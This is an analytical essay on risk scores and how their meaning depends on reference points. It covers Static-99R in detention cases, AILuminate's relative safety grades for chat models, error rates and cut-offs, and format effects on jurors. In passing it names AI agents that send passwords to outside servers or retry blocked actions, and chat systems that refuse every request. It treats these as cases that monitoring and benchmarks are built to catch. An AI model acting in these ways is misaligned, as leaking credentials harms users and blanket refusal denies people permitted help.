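### Evaluators who choose the comparison group

In parts of the United States, a court can detain a person after a prison sentence ends if it finds that he is a "sexually violent predator" who is likely to reoffend. Each side may call an expert, and both experts may use Static-99R. If the man scores 6, one expert can correctly report from the tables a 17.6% chance of reoffending within five years, based on the routine samples, and the other can correctly report a 37.3% chance within ten years, based on the high-risk samples.

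Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 experts who carry out these evaluations. Those who usually worked for the defence were more likely to favour routine samples and five-year rates. They were also more likely to favour reporting confidence intervals and the scale's accuracy, which draw attention to its uncertainty. Those who usually worked for the prosecution tended to favour high-risk samples and ten-year rates. Experts employed by state agencies had preferences closer to those of the prosecution's experts, and were more likely than the others to admit some difficulty choosing a comparison group.

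The survey can't show that being hired by one side changes an expert's habits, because lawyers may hire experts whose habits suit them. The published tables may also explain part of the pattern, since they had no ten-year rates for routine samples until 2021, and an expert who wanted a ten-year figure had to look elsewhere. Neither explanation helps a judge much, because the number that reaches the court still depends on which side hired the expert.

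Helmus and colleagues tell evaluators not to pick whichever figures support a position, and to use the same report template in every case of a given kind. They suggest that reporting every measure is often the least biased choice, partly because readers tend to infer more risk from ratios and levels than from reoffending rates. A court or agency could also set the comparison group and time period before any expert sees a case.

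### Standard risk levels

Standard levels can also limit that choice. Corrections staff usually sum up a risk assessment as "low", "moderate" or "high", but even trained professionals interpret those words differently from one setting to another, according to *Communicating the Results of Criterion Referenced Prediction Measures* (Hanson, Babchishin and colleagues, 2017). The paper replaces the words with the levels shown in the table, for both Static-99R and a related checklist, Static-2002R.

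About 0.4% of people with a record of only non-sexual crime commit a first sexual offence each year, and men at Level I are no more likely than that to commit a new one. Men at Level III have the average risk for men with a sexual offence on their record. The risk is roughly twice that average at Level IVa and three to four times the average at Level IVb. Each level's description also covers the problems and strengths typical of men at that level, and how much treatment is likely to reduce their risk.

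With the new levels, agreement in risk classification rose from 51% to 72%. This is agreement between categories, which also depends on the number and width of the categories. It doesn't measure whether two evaluators would score the same man alike. Hanson and colleagues also argue that a level supports the same conclusions whichever checklist an evaluator used. The 2021 tables don't fully support this. A score of 4 on Static-99R means Level IVa, "above average", with a five-year rate of 9.2% in routine samples. A score of 4 on Static-2002R means Level III, "average", with a rate of 9.7%. The two tables come from different samples, and 11% of the men in the Static-2002R samples reoffended within five years, compared with 6.7% in the Static-99R samples. The levels rank men within a group, so the same level can still correspond to different absolute risks.

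### Grading chat systems against a reference system

AILuminate is a safety benchmark for chat systems from MLCommons, a non-profit whose board includes companies and academics. The official test consists of 12,000 hidden prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm. A group of judge models decides whether each response violates a written standard. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, define a system's score S as the percentage of its responses that violate the standard, and then divide it by the score of a reference system:

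S* = S ÷ S_ref

| Grade | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Excellent | S is 0.1% or less |
| Very Good | S* is 0.5 or less |
| Good | S* is between 0.5 and 1.5 |
| Fair | S* is at least 1.5 but below 3 |
| Poor | S* is 3 or more |

The reference system is a composite of the two best-scoring "accessible" systems, meaning those with fewer than 15 billion parameters and relatively open weights. MLCommons uses the worse of their two scores, so at least two such systems are always rated Good or better.

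That choice strongly affects the grades. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* lists English results for 15 systems: four Very Good, eight Good, two Fair, one Poor and none Excellent. Gemma 2 9b, a Google model small enough to count as accessible, was one of the four graded Very Good. To get that grade, it must have had at most half as many violations as the reference, so a weaker model set the reference score. If MLCommons had used the better of the two scores, that weaker model would have had at least twice as many violations as the reference and could have got a Fair at best.

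MLCommons's *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes the middle grade, Good, first as "a competitive level of safety" for a general-purpose chatbot and later as "the minimum acceptable level of safety". The calculation supports only the first description, because every system on the market could be similar to the reference and still be too dangerous for a children's helpline.

Dividing by a reference score helps when the prompts change. If a new set of prompts doubles every system's violations, the ratios stay the same, but the absolute goal for an Excellent becomes twice as hard to reach. Ghosh and colleagues also expect the division to cancel much of the judge models' error, because the judges make the same kinds of mistake on the reference system. But it cancels only errors that multiply both scores by the same factor. If a system's true score is 0.5%, the reference's is 1.5%, and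 the judges wrongly flag 1% of acceptable responses from each, the measured scores are about 1.5% and 2.5%. The ratio then rises from 0.33 to 0.6, and the grade drops from Very Good to Good. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that the margin of error can span several grades.

The grades for single hazards are even less certain, because each category has only 1,000 prompts. An Excellent grade allows one violation, which in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of more than 0.5%, over five times the goal.

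### When the reference system ages

Ghosh and colleagues expect the best small models to improve, which would raise the standard for every grade except Excellent. For example, the reference score could fall from 1.2% to 0.4% while two older systems remain unchanged.

| System's score | Grade when the reference is 1.2% | Grade when the reference is 0.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Very Good (ratio 0.42) | Good (ratio 1.25) |
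| 1.5% | Good (ratio 1.25) | Poor (ratio 3.75) |

A buyer who compared old and new certificates might conclude that both systems had become less safe. If the old reference were kept instead, new systems could earn a Very Good for beating a small model from years ago. The scale also stops separating Very Good from Excellent once the reference score falls to 0.2%, because half of that is 0.1%, the absolute goal.

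MLCommons handles this with version numbers. A company that publishes a result from a retired version must declare that result obsolete and unfit for safety decisions. Under MLCommons' rules for publicity, anyone who states a grade must also give the language, version and retrieval date, and may compare the grade only with results from the same version and language. But the language and version don't always identify a single result. MLCommons has published two lists of grades labelled English and version 1.0, and they differ on two systems. On the longer list, which covers 15 systems, Gemma 2 9b has a Very Good and Mistral Large with output moderation has a Good. On the shorter list, these two grades are swapped. MLCommons doesn't explain the difference in either list. The shorter list also omits three systems that qualified, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, because each company either prohibited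 testing or asked MLCommons to leave out the results.

Readers can't easily tell which version of AILuminate is current. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025) covered the release of version 1.1 in February 2025, and MLCommons' question-and-answer page describes that version, but in June 2026 MLCommons' main page for the benchmark still described version 1.0. The Chinese test was still a version 0.5 demonstration in May, and MLCommons withheld the names of the systems. The English results for version 1.0 cover systems such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, so they can't help a buyer choosing among the models of late 2026.

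The prompts go out of date as well. MLCommons (2026) warns that an old benchmark keeps producing grades after it stops reflecting real risk, either because models have advanced beyond the prompts or because developers have trained on them. It cites BenchRisk, an independent framework that rates how well benchmarks hold up over time. The median score for 26 benchmarks was 5 out of 100, and AILuminate scored 75. MLCommons plans to retire prompts that no longer separate good systems from bad ones and add new ones from a reserve.

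To choose those prompts, MLCommons intends to use item response theory, a method from school testing. In a common form, the probability that a model responds safely to a prompt is

P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's safety, b is the prompt's difficulty and a is how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. Once an analyst has estimated a and b for each prompt, two models can get comparable values of θ from different prompts. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted such models to eight safety benchmarks and 192 language models. For several of the benchmarks, about ten well-chosen prompts were enough to recover a model's score. They also found that most of the variation between models came from three separate traits: strictness in refusing, truthfulness, and handling of harm that depends on context. A single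 safety grade mixes traits like these together.

A system that refused every request could get an Excellent grade from AILuminate, although MLCommons considers such systems rare. The Safety Index in Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) accounts for this by combining the percentage of harmful requests a model refuses with the percentage of harmless ones it answers, giving more weight to the refusals. A model's index doesn't fall when its competitors improve. But a cautious model and a more helpful one can have the same index, so a reader needs both percentages to tell them apart.

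### Levels defined by described examples

A written description can anchor a scale without a comparison group, as in the TIMSS school tests. For ratings that people give, a well-known method is the behaviourally anchored rating scale, which puts a short example of behaviour beside each of several points.

Smith and Kendall (1963) developed the method with head nurses in *Retranslation of Expectations*. One group of nurses listed the qualities that matter in nursing and wrote examples of good and bad behaviour for each. Another group saw the examples without their headings and decided which quality each one illustrated. Smith and Kendall dropped the examples that people couldn't place reliably. Nurses then rated how good or bad the remaining behaviours were, and only examples whose ratings agreed closely went onto the scale.

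The company with the AI agent could build a seven-point severity scale in the same way. Point 2 might read "retried a blocked action once, then asked the user", and point 6 "sent a password to an outside server". Developers who give scored examples to a judge model use the same idea.

The evidence that such examples improve agreement is weak. In *Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (1975), Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis reviewed the early research and found little reason to think that these scales gave more reliable ratings than simpler formats. Landy and Farr, in *Performance Rating* (1980), suggested that researchers stop studying rating formats altogether. CVSS defines every answer in writing, yet Wunder's participants barely agreed on whether a common attack needs a user to take part. Real cases often fall between the examples, and each rater has to decide which one is closest.

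Practice with the examples seems to help more than the examples alone. In frame-of-reference training, raters score sample cases, compare their scores with experts' scores and discuss the differences. *Rater Training Revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) combined the studies of this training and found that it improved accuracy by about half a standard deviation on average.

Anchoring vignettes correct for differences between raters after scoring. Each rater scores the real case and the same few short, invented cases. For example, two reviewers might rate the severity of one session from 1 to 10, along with a mild vignette and a serious one.

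| | Mild vignette | Real session | Serious vignette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| Reviewer B | 1 | 4 | 5 |

Reviewers A and B rate the session two points apart, but both place it between the mild and serious vignettes. An analyst can replace each rating with its position relative to the vignettes: below the mild one, equal to it, between the two, equal to the serious one, or above it. A and B then agree exactly, although the five positions are coarser than the original ten-point scale.

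King, Murray and colleagues (2004) introduced the method in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*. They asked people in China and Mexico how much say they had in getting their government to address issues that interested them. The Chinese respondents reported having more say than the Mexicans, who had recently voted out a party that had governed for decades. The researchers also asked respondents to rate invented people, including a man without clean drinking water who can't vote and suffers in silence. Many Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When the researchers used these ratings to correct the self-reports, the Mexicans ranked higher than the Chinese.

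The correction assumes that each person uses the scale in the same way for the vignettes and the real case, and that everyone understands the vignettes alike. Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011) tested both assumptions in *Slipping Anchor?*, using ratings that older people in England gave of their own memory and mobility. Their main tests rejected both, although a weaker test did not reject the first for memory. Reviewers of AI sessions might violate the first assumption by reading a three-line vignette more charitably than a long log full of failed commands.

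Expert standard setting ties a score to a judgement about what is good enough. In the Angoff method, which licensing bodies use for professional exams, each expert imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates that candidate's chance of answering each question correctly. Estimates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 for three questions add up to a pass mark of 1.9. MLCommons would need something like this to support its claim that a rating of Good is the minimum acceptable level.

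Experts find these estimates hard to make, so organisers often show them how real candidates did. In *Judges' Use of Examinee Performance Data in an Angoff Standard-Setting Exercise for a Medical Licensing Examination*, Clauser, Mee and colleagues (2009) gave experts accurate figures for some questions and falsified figures for others. The experts changed their estimates substantially in both cases, so the anchoring effect can distort the standard that is meant to serve as the scale's reference point.

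## Cut-offs, labels and their error rates

Somebody has to choose the cut-off on a risk score, just as experts choose the pass mark in an Angoff exercise. Whoever chooses the cut-off can base it on how bad each kind of mistake would be, how many cases reviewers have time for, or how many cases the organisation wants to call "high risk".

### Cut-offs based on the costs of errors

The surgeons' 10% rule and the umbrella rule are both examples of a general formula. If a false alarm costs C_FP, a missed case costs C_FN and correct decisions cost nothing, acting on a case with a calibrated probability p has the lower expected cost when

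p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the company with the AI agent thinks a missed harmful session is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, it should investigate every session with a risk above 1/20, or 5%, which corresponds to a score of about 57 on the Platt curve fitted earlier. The same formula gives the ratio implied by an existing cut-off. A score of 60 corresponds to a risk of 6.5% on that curve, so a company with a cut-off of 60 is treating a missed harmful session as about 14 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation, even if nobody there has considered the ratio.

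Patients often come to harm even after a correct decision. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019) account for this in an example with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*. They estimate that 95% of women die or become severely ill if doctors miss a cancer, 15% if doctors find and treat it, 5% if doctors operate on a benign tumour, and 0% if doctors correctly leave a benign tumour alone. Finding a cancer therefore lowers the percentage harmed by 80 points rather than 95, while operating on a benign tumour raises it by 5, so the cut-off is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

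Researchers often skip this step and pick the cut-off that gives the fewest errors on their data. For ADNEX that was 31%. The table applies the accuracy figures from Wynants and colleagues to 1,000 women, 410 of whom have cancer, the same proportion as in their data. The last column counts only the deaths and severe illnesses that correct decisions would have prevented.

| Cut-off | Missed cancers | Unnecessary operations | All mistakes | Preventable deaths and severe illnesses |
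|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 8 | 230 | 238 | 18 |
| 31% | 49 | 89 | 138 | 44 |

The 31% cut-off results in 100 fewer errors but more than twice as much harm, because the rule used to choose it treats a missed cancer and an unnecessary operation as equally bad.

If all mistakes count equally and the probabilities are calibrated, the cut-off should be 50%. The cut-off came out at 31% because about 60% of the women with estimates between 31% and 50% had cancer, so the model understated the risk in that range. Miscalibration can also cancel the benefit of a well-chosen cut-off. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example where a missed case is treated as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the cut-off is one third. Patients with a true risk of 40% should be above it, but an overconfident model estimates their risk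 at 23%.

*Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* points out that a score used for one decision only has to put cases on the correct side of the cut-off, so it doesn't have to be calibrated everywhere. If the company investigates everything above 5%, a session with a true risk of 50% will be investigated whether the monitor gives it a probability of 50% or 95%. If the costs or the base rate may change, the score has to be calibrated over the whole range where the cut-off might fall.

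Another popular rule is to maximise the Youden index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Blum's group used it for the Swiss mammograms. Klontzas, Groot Lipman and colleagues (2025), in *ESR Essentials*, advise radiologists not to use it uncritically, because equal weight for sensitivity and specificity rarely makes sense in practice. When the outcome is rare, weighting the two equally gives individual cases very unequal weights. In the monitoring example, catching one more harmful session raises sensitivity by 1/100, and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,900. Maximising the index therefore means accepting up to 99 more false alarms for each additional harmful session caught, because the base rate is 1%. Among the band boundaries, the index is highest at a cut-off of 40, which flags 1,000 sessions.

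Different decisions about the same patient can also need different cut-offs. Wynants and colleagues note that the cut-off should be higher for surgery than for an MRI scan. But English and Welsh guidelines use a single figure, 3%, for most urgent cancer referrals. In *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*, Nicholson, Funston and colleagues (2025) argue for a lower cut-off where the next test is cheap and nearly harmless, such as a chest X-ray, and a higher one where it is expensive or risky, such as an endoscopy. Clinicians agreed on the 3% figure, which replaced 5% in 2015, after weighing earlier diagnosis against patients' anxiety and the risk of overloading the health service.

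### Cut-offs based on capacity or a chosen share

The cut-off often depends only on how much time reviewers have. If the company's investigators can open 300 of every 10,000 sessions, the cut-off is 60 and they find 60 harmful sessions. If the team shrinks and can open only 60, the cut-off rises to 80 and they find 30. The two kinds of error are as serious as before, and at a 5% threshold the sessions in the 60–79 band are still worth opening as a group. A manager who knows both cut-offs can see that the smaller team misses 30 more harmful sessions and does 240 fewer investigations.

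Hospitals also have limited staff time. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a paper on end-of-life care, bases the cut-off on the share of patients who will trigger an alert, because the usual cost-based analysis doesn't account for this limit.

When capacity is fixed, the ranking at the top of the list matters most. In *Forks Over Knives* (2020), Greene, Shmueli and colleagues recommend judging criminal-justice tools by lift, which is the share of true cases among the top-ranked people divided by the share among everyone. The monitor's lift is 20 for its top 300 sessions and 50 for its top 60. Greene and colleagues cite a comparison in which two methods of predicting reoffending had very similar AUCs, but one ranked the highest-risk offenders much more accurately. They also ask whether it is fair to act against the top few per cent of people when even their risk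 is low.

Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, calculated what a radiology practice would lose by reducing its workload. They ran Mirai, an open-source model that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year, on 114,229 old screening mammograms, 864 of them from women with cancer. They then simulated a policy in which radiologists don't read examinations that score at or below the cut-off.

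| | Cut-off 0.05 | Cut-off 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations nobody reads | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them | 49 | 223 |
| Of these, cancers that radiologists had caught | 30 | 141 |
| Unnecessary recalls avoided | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The 0.20 cut-off maximises the Youden index. At a cut-off of 0.05, the policy might miss no additional cancers overall if radiologists, with fewer images to read, found 30% of the cancers they had previously missed among the remaining examinations. The 30% is an assumption, and according to the paper the real figure is unknown.

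The 2026 simulation assigns no value to each kind of error, on the grounds that such values are hard to define and to justify economically or ethically. A practice still makes that judgement when it chooses between the two columns. Moving from 0.05 to 0.20 saves 44,093 readings but misses 111 more cancers that radiologists would have caught, not counting any gain from the lighter workload. For each additional missed cancer, about 400 readings are saved and some 30 unnecessary recalls are avoided. The table shows this trade-off without requiring agreement on a ratio first, which is probably easier for a committee.

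Some organisations instead decide in advance what share of cases should count as high risk. Greene and colleagues report that criminal-justice agencies often adjust a tool's output until the levels match the distribution they want or expect. They do this because a tool that rated 90% of people on probation "high risk" would be useless for deciding whom to supervise closely. Transpara's vendor also fixes the shares in advance. *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness* lists scores of 1 to 7 as low risk, 8 and 9 as intermediate and 10 as elevated, so about 70%, 20% and 10% of examinations fall into the three groups by design.

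A company that always flags its top 3% of sessions can plan its staffing easily, but "high risk" then describes only a session's rank.

### Low, medium and high

Suppose the company replaces the monitor's scores with three labels: "low" below 40, "medium" from 40 to 59 and "high" from 60. Harm occurs in 0.2% of the low sessions, 2.9% of the medium ones and 20% of the high ones. An analyst with time for only 60 sessions could open the 60 with the highest scores and find 30 harmful ones. With only the labels, the analyst would have to pick 60 of the 300 "high" sessions at random and would find about 12.

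Labels also make nearly identical cases look very different. A session with a score of 59 is "medium" and one with a 60 is "high", although the Platt curve puts their risks at 6.0% and 6.5%. Even a woman with a 30% risk of cancer could be "low risk" if the cut-off is 31%. Wynants and colleagues prefer calibrated probabilities when people have time to discuss them. For example, couples having difficulty conceiving may find an estimate of their chances useful even if the model discriminates only moderately. The researchers think groups linked to recommended actions work better in an emergency, when staff have to act at once.

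Readers may also draw false conclusions from labels. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit, warns in *Requirement 4* that judges might assume a tool's ordered categories are similar in size, stand for absolute levels of risk and cover the whole range. On a five-level scale, level 1 would then mean a risk of up to 20% and level 5 a risk above 80%. On the Pretrial Risk Assessment, which has five levels, only 35% of defendants at the highest level missed court or were arrested again before trial. The separate rates of missed court and rearrest were each below 20% at every level, which a judge making that assumption would expect only at level 1.

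Colorado's pretrial tool has categories of unequal width. The lowest covers scores from 0 to 17 and the highest covers scores from 51 to 82. In the highest category, 51% of people came to court. Transpara's three categories are even less evenly spaced. Ambinder and colleagues report that the vendor's expected cancer rate is 16 times as high for intermediate examinations as for low ones, and about 42 times as high for elevated examinations as for intermediate ones. A reader who made the assumptions that Partnership on AI warns judges might make would be badly wrong about all three tools, though only an experiment can show whether judges do make them.

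The main argument for labels is consistency. Two judges who see "20%" may treat similar defendants differently if one considers it high and the other low, whereas a shared label at least gives them the same starting point. Greene and colleagues support this argument with a study in which federal judges in New York attached different probabilities to legal standards such as "beyond a reasonable doubt". That study could equally count against labels, since the judges disagreed about what a phrase means in numbers. Greene and colleagues also cite a review that found little evidence that risk categories lead to better-informed decisions.

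Two tools can also label one person differently. In a 2018 Iowa case, *State v. Gordon*, a three-category tool rated the defendant "high risk" for another sexual offence, and the five-category Static-99R rated him "average". A person's label can change when a threshold moves, even if their risk stays the same. In 2013 two American heart organisations lowered the commonly accepted thresholds for preventing heart disease, and a federal task force later raised them again.

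Words that experts choose for themselves have similar problems. MIT News' *New method assesses and improves the reliability of radiologists’ diagnostic reports* (2025) describes a study that compared phrases in X-ray reports with how often patients had the condition. Radiologists tended to be overconfident when they wrote "very likely" and underconfident when they wrote "possibly". They were also generally underconfident about partial collapse of the lung, a common condition, and overconfident about infection. The researchers propose a table of substitute phrases for each condition, such as "likely present" instead of "present". They haven't yet tested whether radiologists would follow it.

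An organisation can keep labels and avoid most of this confusion by printing the observed frequency beside each one, as in "high (20% harmful)". Reviewers then share a category for the decision and don't have to guess what it means.

### Error rates for every possible cut-off

Bernstein, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Is a score enough?*, propose giving radiologists two error rates with every score. They first list six reasons why a bare severity score has no shared meaning:

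1. Vendors use different scales. MammoScreen scores mammograms from 1 to 10, while iCAD uses what appear to be percentages.
2. A software update can change the meaning of a vendor's own scores.
3. Two radiologists may disagree about which score justifies a biopsy.
4. One radiologist's reading of a score may change with experience.
5. Radiologists usually don't know how the scores are distributed, either in the training data or among their own patients.
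6. Many programs show severity in colours, which have different meanings in different cultures. About 8% of men of European descent are red-green colour-blind.

Larsen's comparison of two Transpara versions directly supports the second of these claims. The third and fourth are predictions, based partly on how much radiologists already differ when they read images without AI.

The first proposed rate is the false discovery rate (FDR), the share of cases at or above a given score that do not have the disease. The second is the false omission rate (FOR), the share of cases below that score that have the disease. A hospital runs the software on its own past cases and calculates both rates using each score as the cut-off. For example, a radiologist who sees a score of 0.2 would learn that 98% of examinations with that score or higher showed no cancer, and that 0.24% of those with a lower score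 showed cancer. The table shows the same calculation for the monitoring example.

| Cut-off | Flagged | Harmful | FDR | Unflagged | Harmful | FOR | Risk in the band just above the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,000 | 93 | 96.9% | 7,000 | 7 | 0.10% | 0.65% |
| 40 | 1,000 | 80 | 92% | 9,000 | 20 | 0.22% | 2.9% |
| 60 | 300 | 60 | 80% | 9,700 | 40 | 0.41% | 12.5% |
| 80 | 60 | 30 | 50% | 9,940 | 70 | 0.70% | 50% |

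At a cut-off of 60, 240 of the 300 flags are false, so the false discovery rate (FDR) is 80%. People easily confuse this with the false positive rate, which is only 2.4% because 240 of the 9,900 harmless sessions were flagged.

The false discovery rate (FDR), the share of flags that are false, depends heavily on the base rate. Klontzas and colleagues describe an approved program for finding blood clots in the lungs that catches 94% of clots and correctly clears 95% of scans without one. About 5% of its flags are false when half of all scans show a clot, but 63% are false when only 3% do. In the studies that vendors submit for approval, about half the cases commonly have clots or other disease, which is one reason Bernstein and colleagues want hospitals to use their own records.

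*A universal translator for AI scores* (Chung, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) estimated the false discovery rate (FDR) and false omission rate (FOR) of an open-source breast cancer program on 130,712 mammograms, 907 of them positive. At the low end of the scale, the FDR was 99.27% and the FOR was 0.03%. At the high end, they were 60.98% and 0.65%.

An FOR of 0.65% is close to the base rate of 0.69% because a cut-off that high leaves almost everyone unflagged. The two high-end figures together imply that only about 150 examinations scored above that point and that they contained roughly 60 of the 907 cancers. The FOR may sound safe to a radiologist, who can't see from it alone that such a cut-off would miss more than nine cancers in ten. Reporting the sensitivity as well would solve this.

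A more serious limitation for someone reviewing a single case is that each rate covers all sessions on one side of the cut-off. An analyst who sees a score of 62 and an FDR of 80% may overestimate the risk by concluding that the session has a 20% chance of being harmful. The 20% includes the 60 sessions that scored 80 or more, half of which were harmful. Among sessions scoring 60–79, only 12.5% were harmful. If the company investigates only sessions with a risk above 15%, the analyst would open this one unnecessarily. The FOR understates the risk for sessions just below the cut-off. It is 0.41% for all sessions below 60, but 2.9% for those scoring 40–59.

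The gap is just as large in real data. In the Mirai simulation, 9.2% of the examinations with scores above 0.60 were from women with cancer, but for scores above 0.60 and up to 0.65, the figure was 4.6%. Nicholson and colleagues give a similar example for CA125, a blood test for ovarian cancer that counts as abnormal from 35 units per millilitre. About 9% of women with an abnormal result have the cancer, but the risk at exactly 35 is about 1%. The risk also depends on age. At 38 units, it is estimated at 0.6% for a 45-year-old and 3.1% for a 70-year-old.

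The FDR and FOR are therefore most useful to whoever sets the cut-off, because they describe its errors across all cases. A reviewer deciding one case needs the observed frequency of the outcome at or near that case's score. A hospital can calculate and show all three from the same records.

Bernstein and colleagues hypothesize that radiologists who see the two rates will agree more with one another and make fewer errors, especially false positives. To test this, they suggest having the same radiologists read the same images twice, at least several weeks apart, once with the score alone and once with the score and both rates. Half the radiologists would start in each condition. No published reader study has done this yet. The 2026 simulation had no readers, and the reader study proposed with it would test different cut-offs for skipping examinations.

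The result of such a study is hard to predict, partly because the FDR barely changes with the cut-off when the disease is rare. Raising the Mirai cut-off from 0.05 to 0.20 lowers the FDR from 98.9% to 97.8%, which a radiologist could easily read as no difference. The same change doubles the share of flagged women who have cancer, from 1.1% to 2.2%. If radiologists respond to a 98% FDR by dismissing more flags, they may recall fewer healthy women and miss more cancers.

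## How the format changes the risk that readers infer

Researchers have tested other reference points on students, patients, jurors and a few groups of professionals. Most of these experiments keep the risk the same and change only the words, numbers or graphics that convey it.

### Scores that are hard to judge alone

In *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, Hsee (1996) proposed that people give little weight to an attribute they can't judge on its own, but more weight once they have something to compare it with.

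In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (1999), Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues tested part of this idea on 294 American students. Each student saw one of four scores for a foreign applicant on an unfamiliar exam, then rated her potential to succeed at university from 0 to 10. All the students knew that higher scores were better. One group learned nothing else, another learned that the average score was 1,250, and a third learned that scores ran from 1,100 to 1,400.

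| What students knew about the exam | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| Average score | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| Best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Without a reference point, students rated the best possible score only 0.7 points higher than the worst, which could be due to chance. When they knew the range, the difference was 5.3 points. Students who knew only the average distinguished scores above it from scores below it, but rated 1,300 and 1,400 about the same. If the company with the AI agent tells its analysts only that a typical session scores below 20, they may likewise see both a 62 and an 85 as "high", although the risks in those bands are 12.5% and 50%.

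Readers can react more strongly to a score without judging it more accurately. The students didn't know how well applicants with a 1,300 do at university. Hsee and colleagues also predict that a 20-point gap on a business-school admissions test will look larger to people who think scores run from 550 to 650 than to those who think they run from 400 to 800. Printing a narrow range beside a risk score could therefore make a trivial difference look important.

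In Hsee's earlier paper, 98 students said what they would pay for televisions, each with two ratings. One set had 90 for picture clarity and 9 for warranty, and the other had 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher was better, and they offered more for the clearer set. Hsee then explained that the warranty rating was a number of months. Students who saw both sets still offered more for the clearer one, but those who saw only one set now tended to offer more if it had the longer warranty. Giving the warranty rating a unit had reduced the influence of the clarity rating. A calibrated probability shown among several bare scores could similarly reduce the influence of those scores on a reviewer.

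A number can be hard to judge even when it has a unit. Hsee and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows what $50 is worth but not whether it is a good price for a hotel room in an unfamiliar country. Similarly, an analyst who sees a calibrated risk of 12.5% may not know whether it is high for a session or high enough to justify an investigation.

### Marking where harm begins

Patients who look up their laboratory results online usually see one reference point, the standard range, and many treat every result outside it as equally urgent. In *Effect of Harm Anchors in Visual Displays of Test Results*, Zikmund-Fisher, Scherer and colleagues (2018) asked 1,618 American adults to imagine receiving results slightly outside the range, and then much more extreme ones. Each result appeared as a point on a line. For one group, the line also had a mark further out, labeled "Many doctors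 are not concerned until here".

| Near-normal result | Urgency (1–6), range only | Urgency, with mark | Would seek urgent care, range only | Would seek urgent care, with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver enzyme ALT, 80 U/L | 4.00 | 3.08 | 55.8% | 34.7% |
| Creatinine (kidney function), 2.2 mg/dL | 4.09 | 3.52 | 56.7% | 35.2% |
| Platelets, 135 billion per litre | 3.72 | 3.66 | 50.0% | 44.2% |

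The mark made the liver and kidney results seem less urgent without significantly changing how people reacted to the extreme results. It made little difference for platelet results, possibly because even a modest drop in platelets below the standard range can matter. Coloured bands with labels such as "borderline high" worked no better than the plain range for the liver result, and 58.1% of the people who saw them wanted urgent care.

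The added mark shows which results are dangerous, whereas a standard range shows only which are usual. A percentile on the monitor's score is more like the standard range, since an analyst learns from it only that a 62 is unusual. The company could add a mark at 57, where the fitted risk reaches its 5% threshold for investigation. But Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that such marks depend on judgement. Doctors may reasonably disagree about where to put one, and the right place can differ between patients. A mark in the wrong place might reassure people who should be worried.

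These participants were members of the public responding to hypothetical results, which is typical of the field. *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Laboratory Test Results*, a 2024 review, includes 16 studies that used hypothetical results and only two that used any real ones.

### One Static-99R score in three formats

Juror experiments are closer to the reviewer's task because the participants judge somebody else's risk. Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* describes an experiment that Varela, Boccaccini and colleagues published in 2014. The researchers gave 211 people who had reported for jury duty a short tutorial on Static-99R and a description of an offender who had scored 1 or 6 on it. Each person read about the offender's risk in one of three formats.

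| Format | Score of 1 | Score of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Low risk | High risk |
| Risk ratio | Three-quarters of the typical offender's rate | 2.91 times the typical offender's rate |
| Absolute rate | 9.4% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years | 31.2% rearrested for a sexual offence within five years |

People rated the man who scored 6 as significantly riskier than the man who scored 1 only when they read a category. They rated the man who scored 6 as riskier when they read "high" than when they read either of the numbers. Almost 80% of those who read the risk ratio for the low score, which put the man's rate at three-quarters of the typical one, mistakenly said he was more likely than other offenders to reoffend.

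Varela and colleagues suggest that the jurors' existing beliefs may have outweighed the numbers. Across all the formats, 95% of participants said the man would commit another sexual offence within five years. Earlier surveys found that 75% to 80% of the public expect sexual offenders to reoffend, while the observed rate across studies was about 11.5%. Participants distinguished most between the two men when they saw the category, mainly because it raised their ratings of the man with a 6. Even among men with a score of 6, about two-thirds had no new arrest for a sexual offence within five years.

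The effect of format didn't appear when other researchers adapted the experiment. In *Same Score, Different Audience, Different Message* (2023), 166 members of the public rated the higher-scoring offender as riskier whichever format they read. Risk level and format together explained 9% of the variation in ratings, and adding participants' personality and attitudes, including attitudes towards sex offenders, raised this to 34%. Both experiments were fairly small. The 2014 result could be partly chance, because only about 35 people saw each combination of score and format, and the later experiment could have missed a modest effect.

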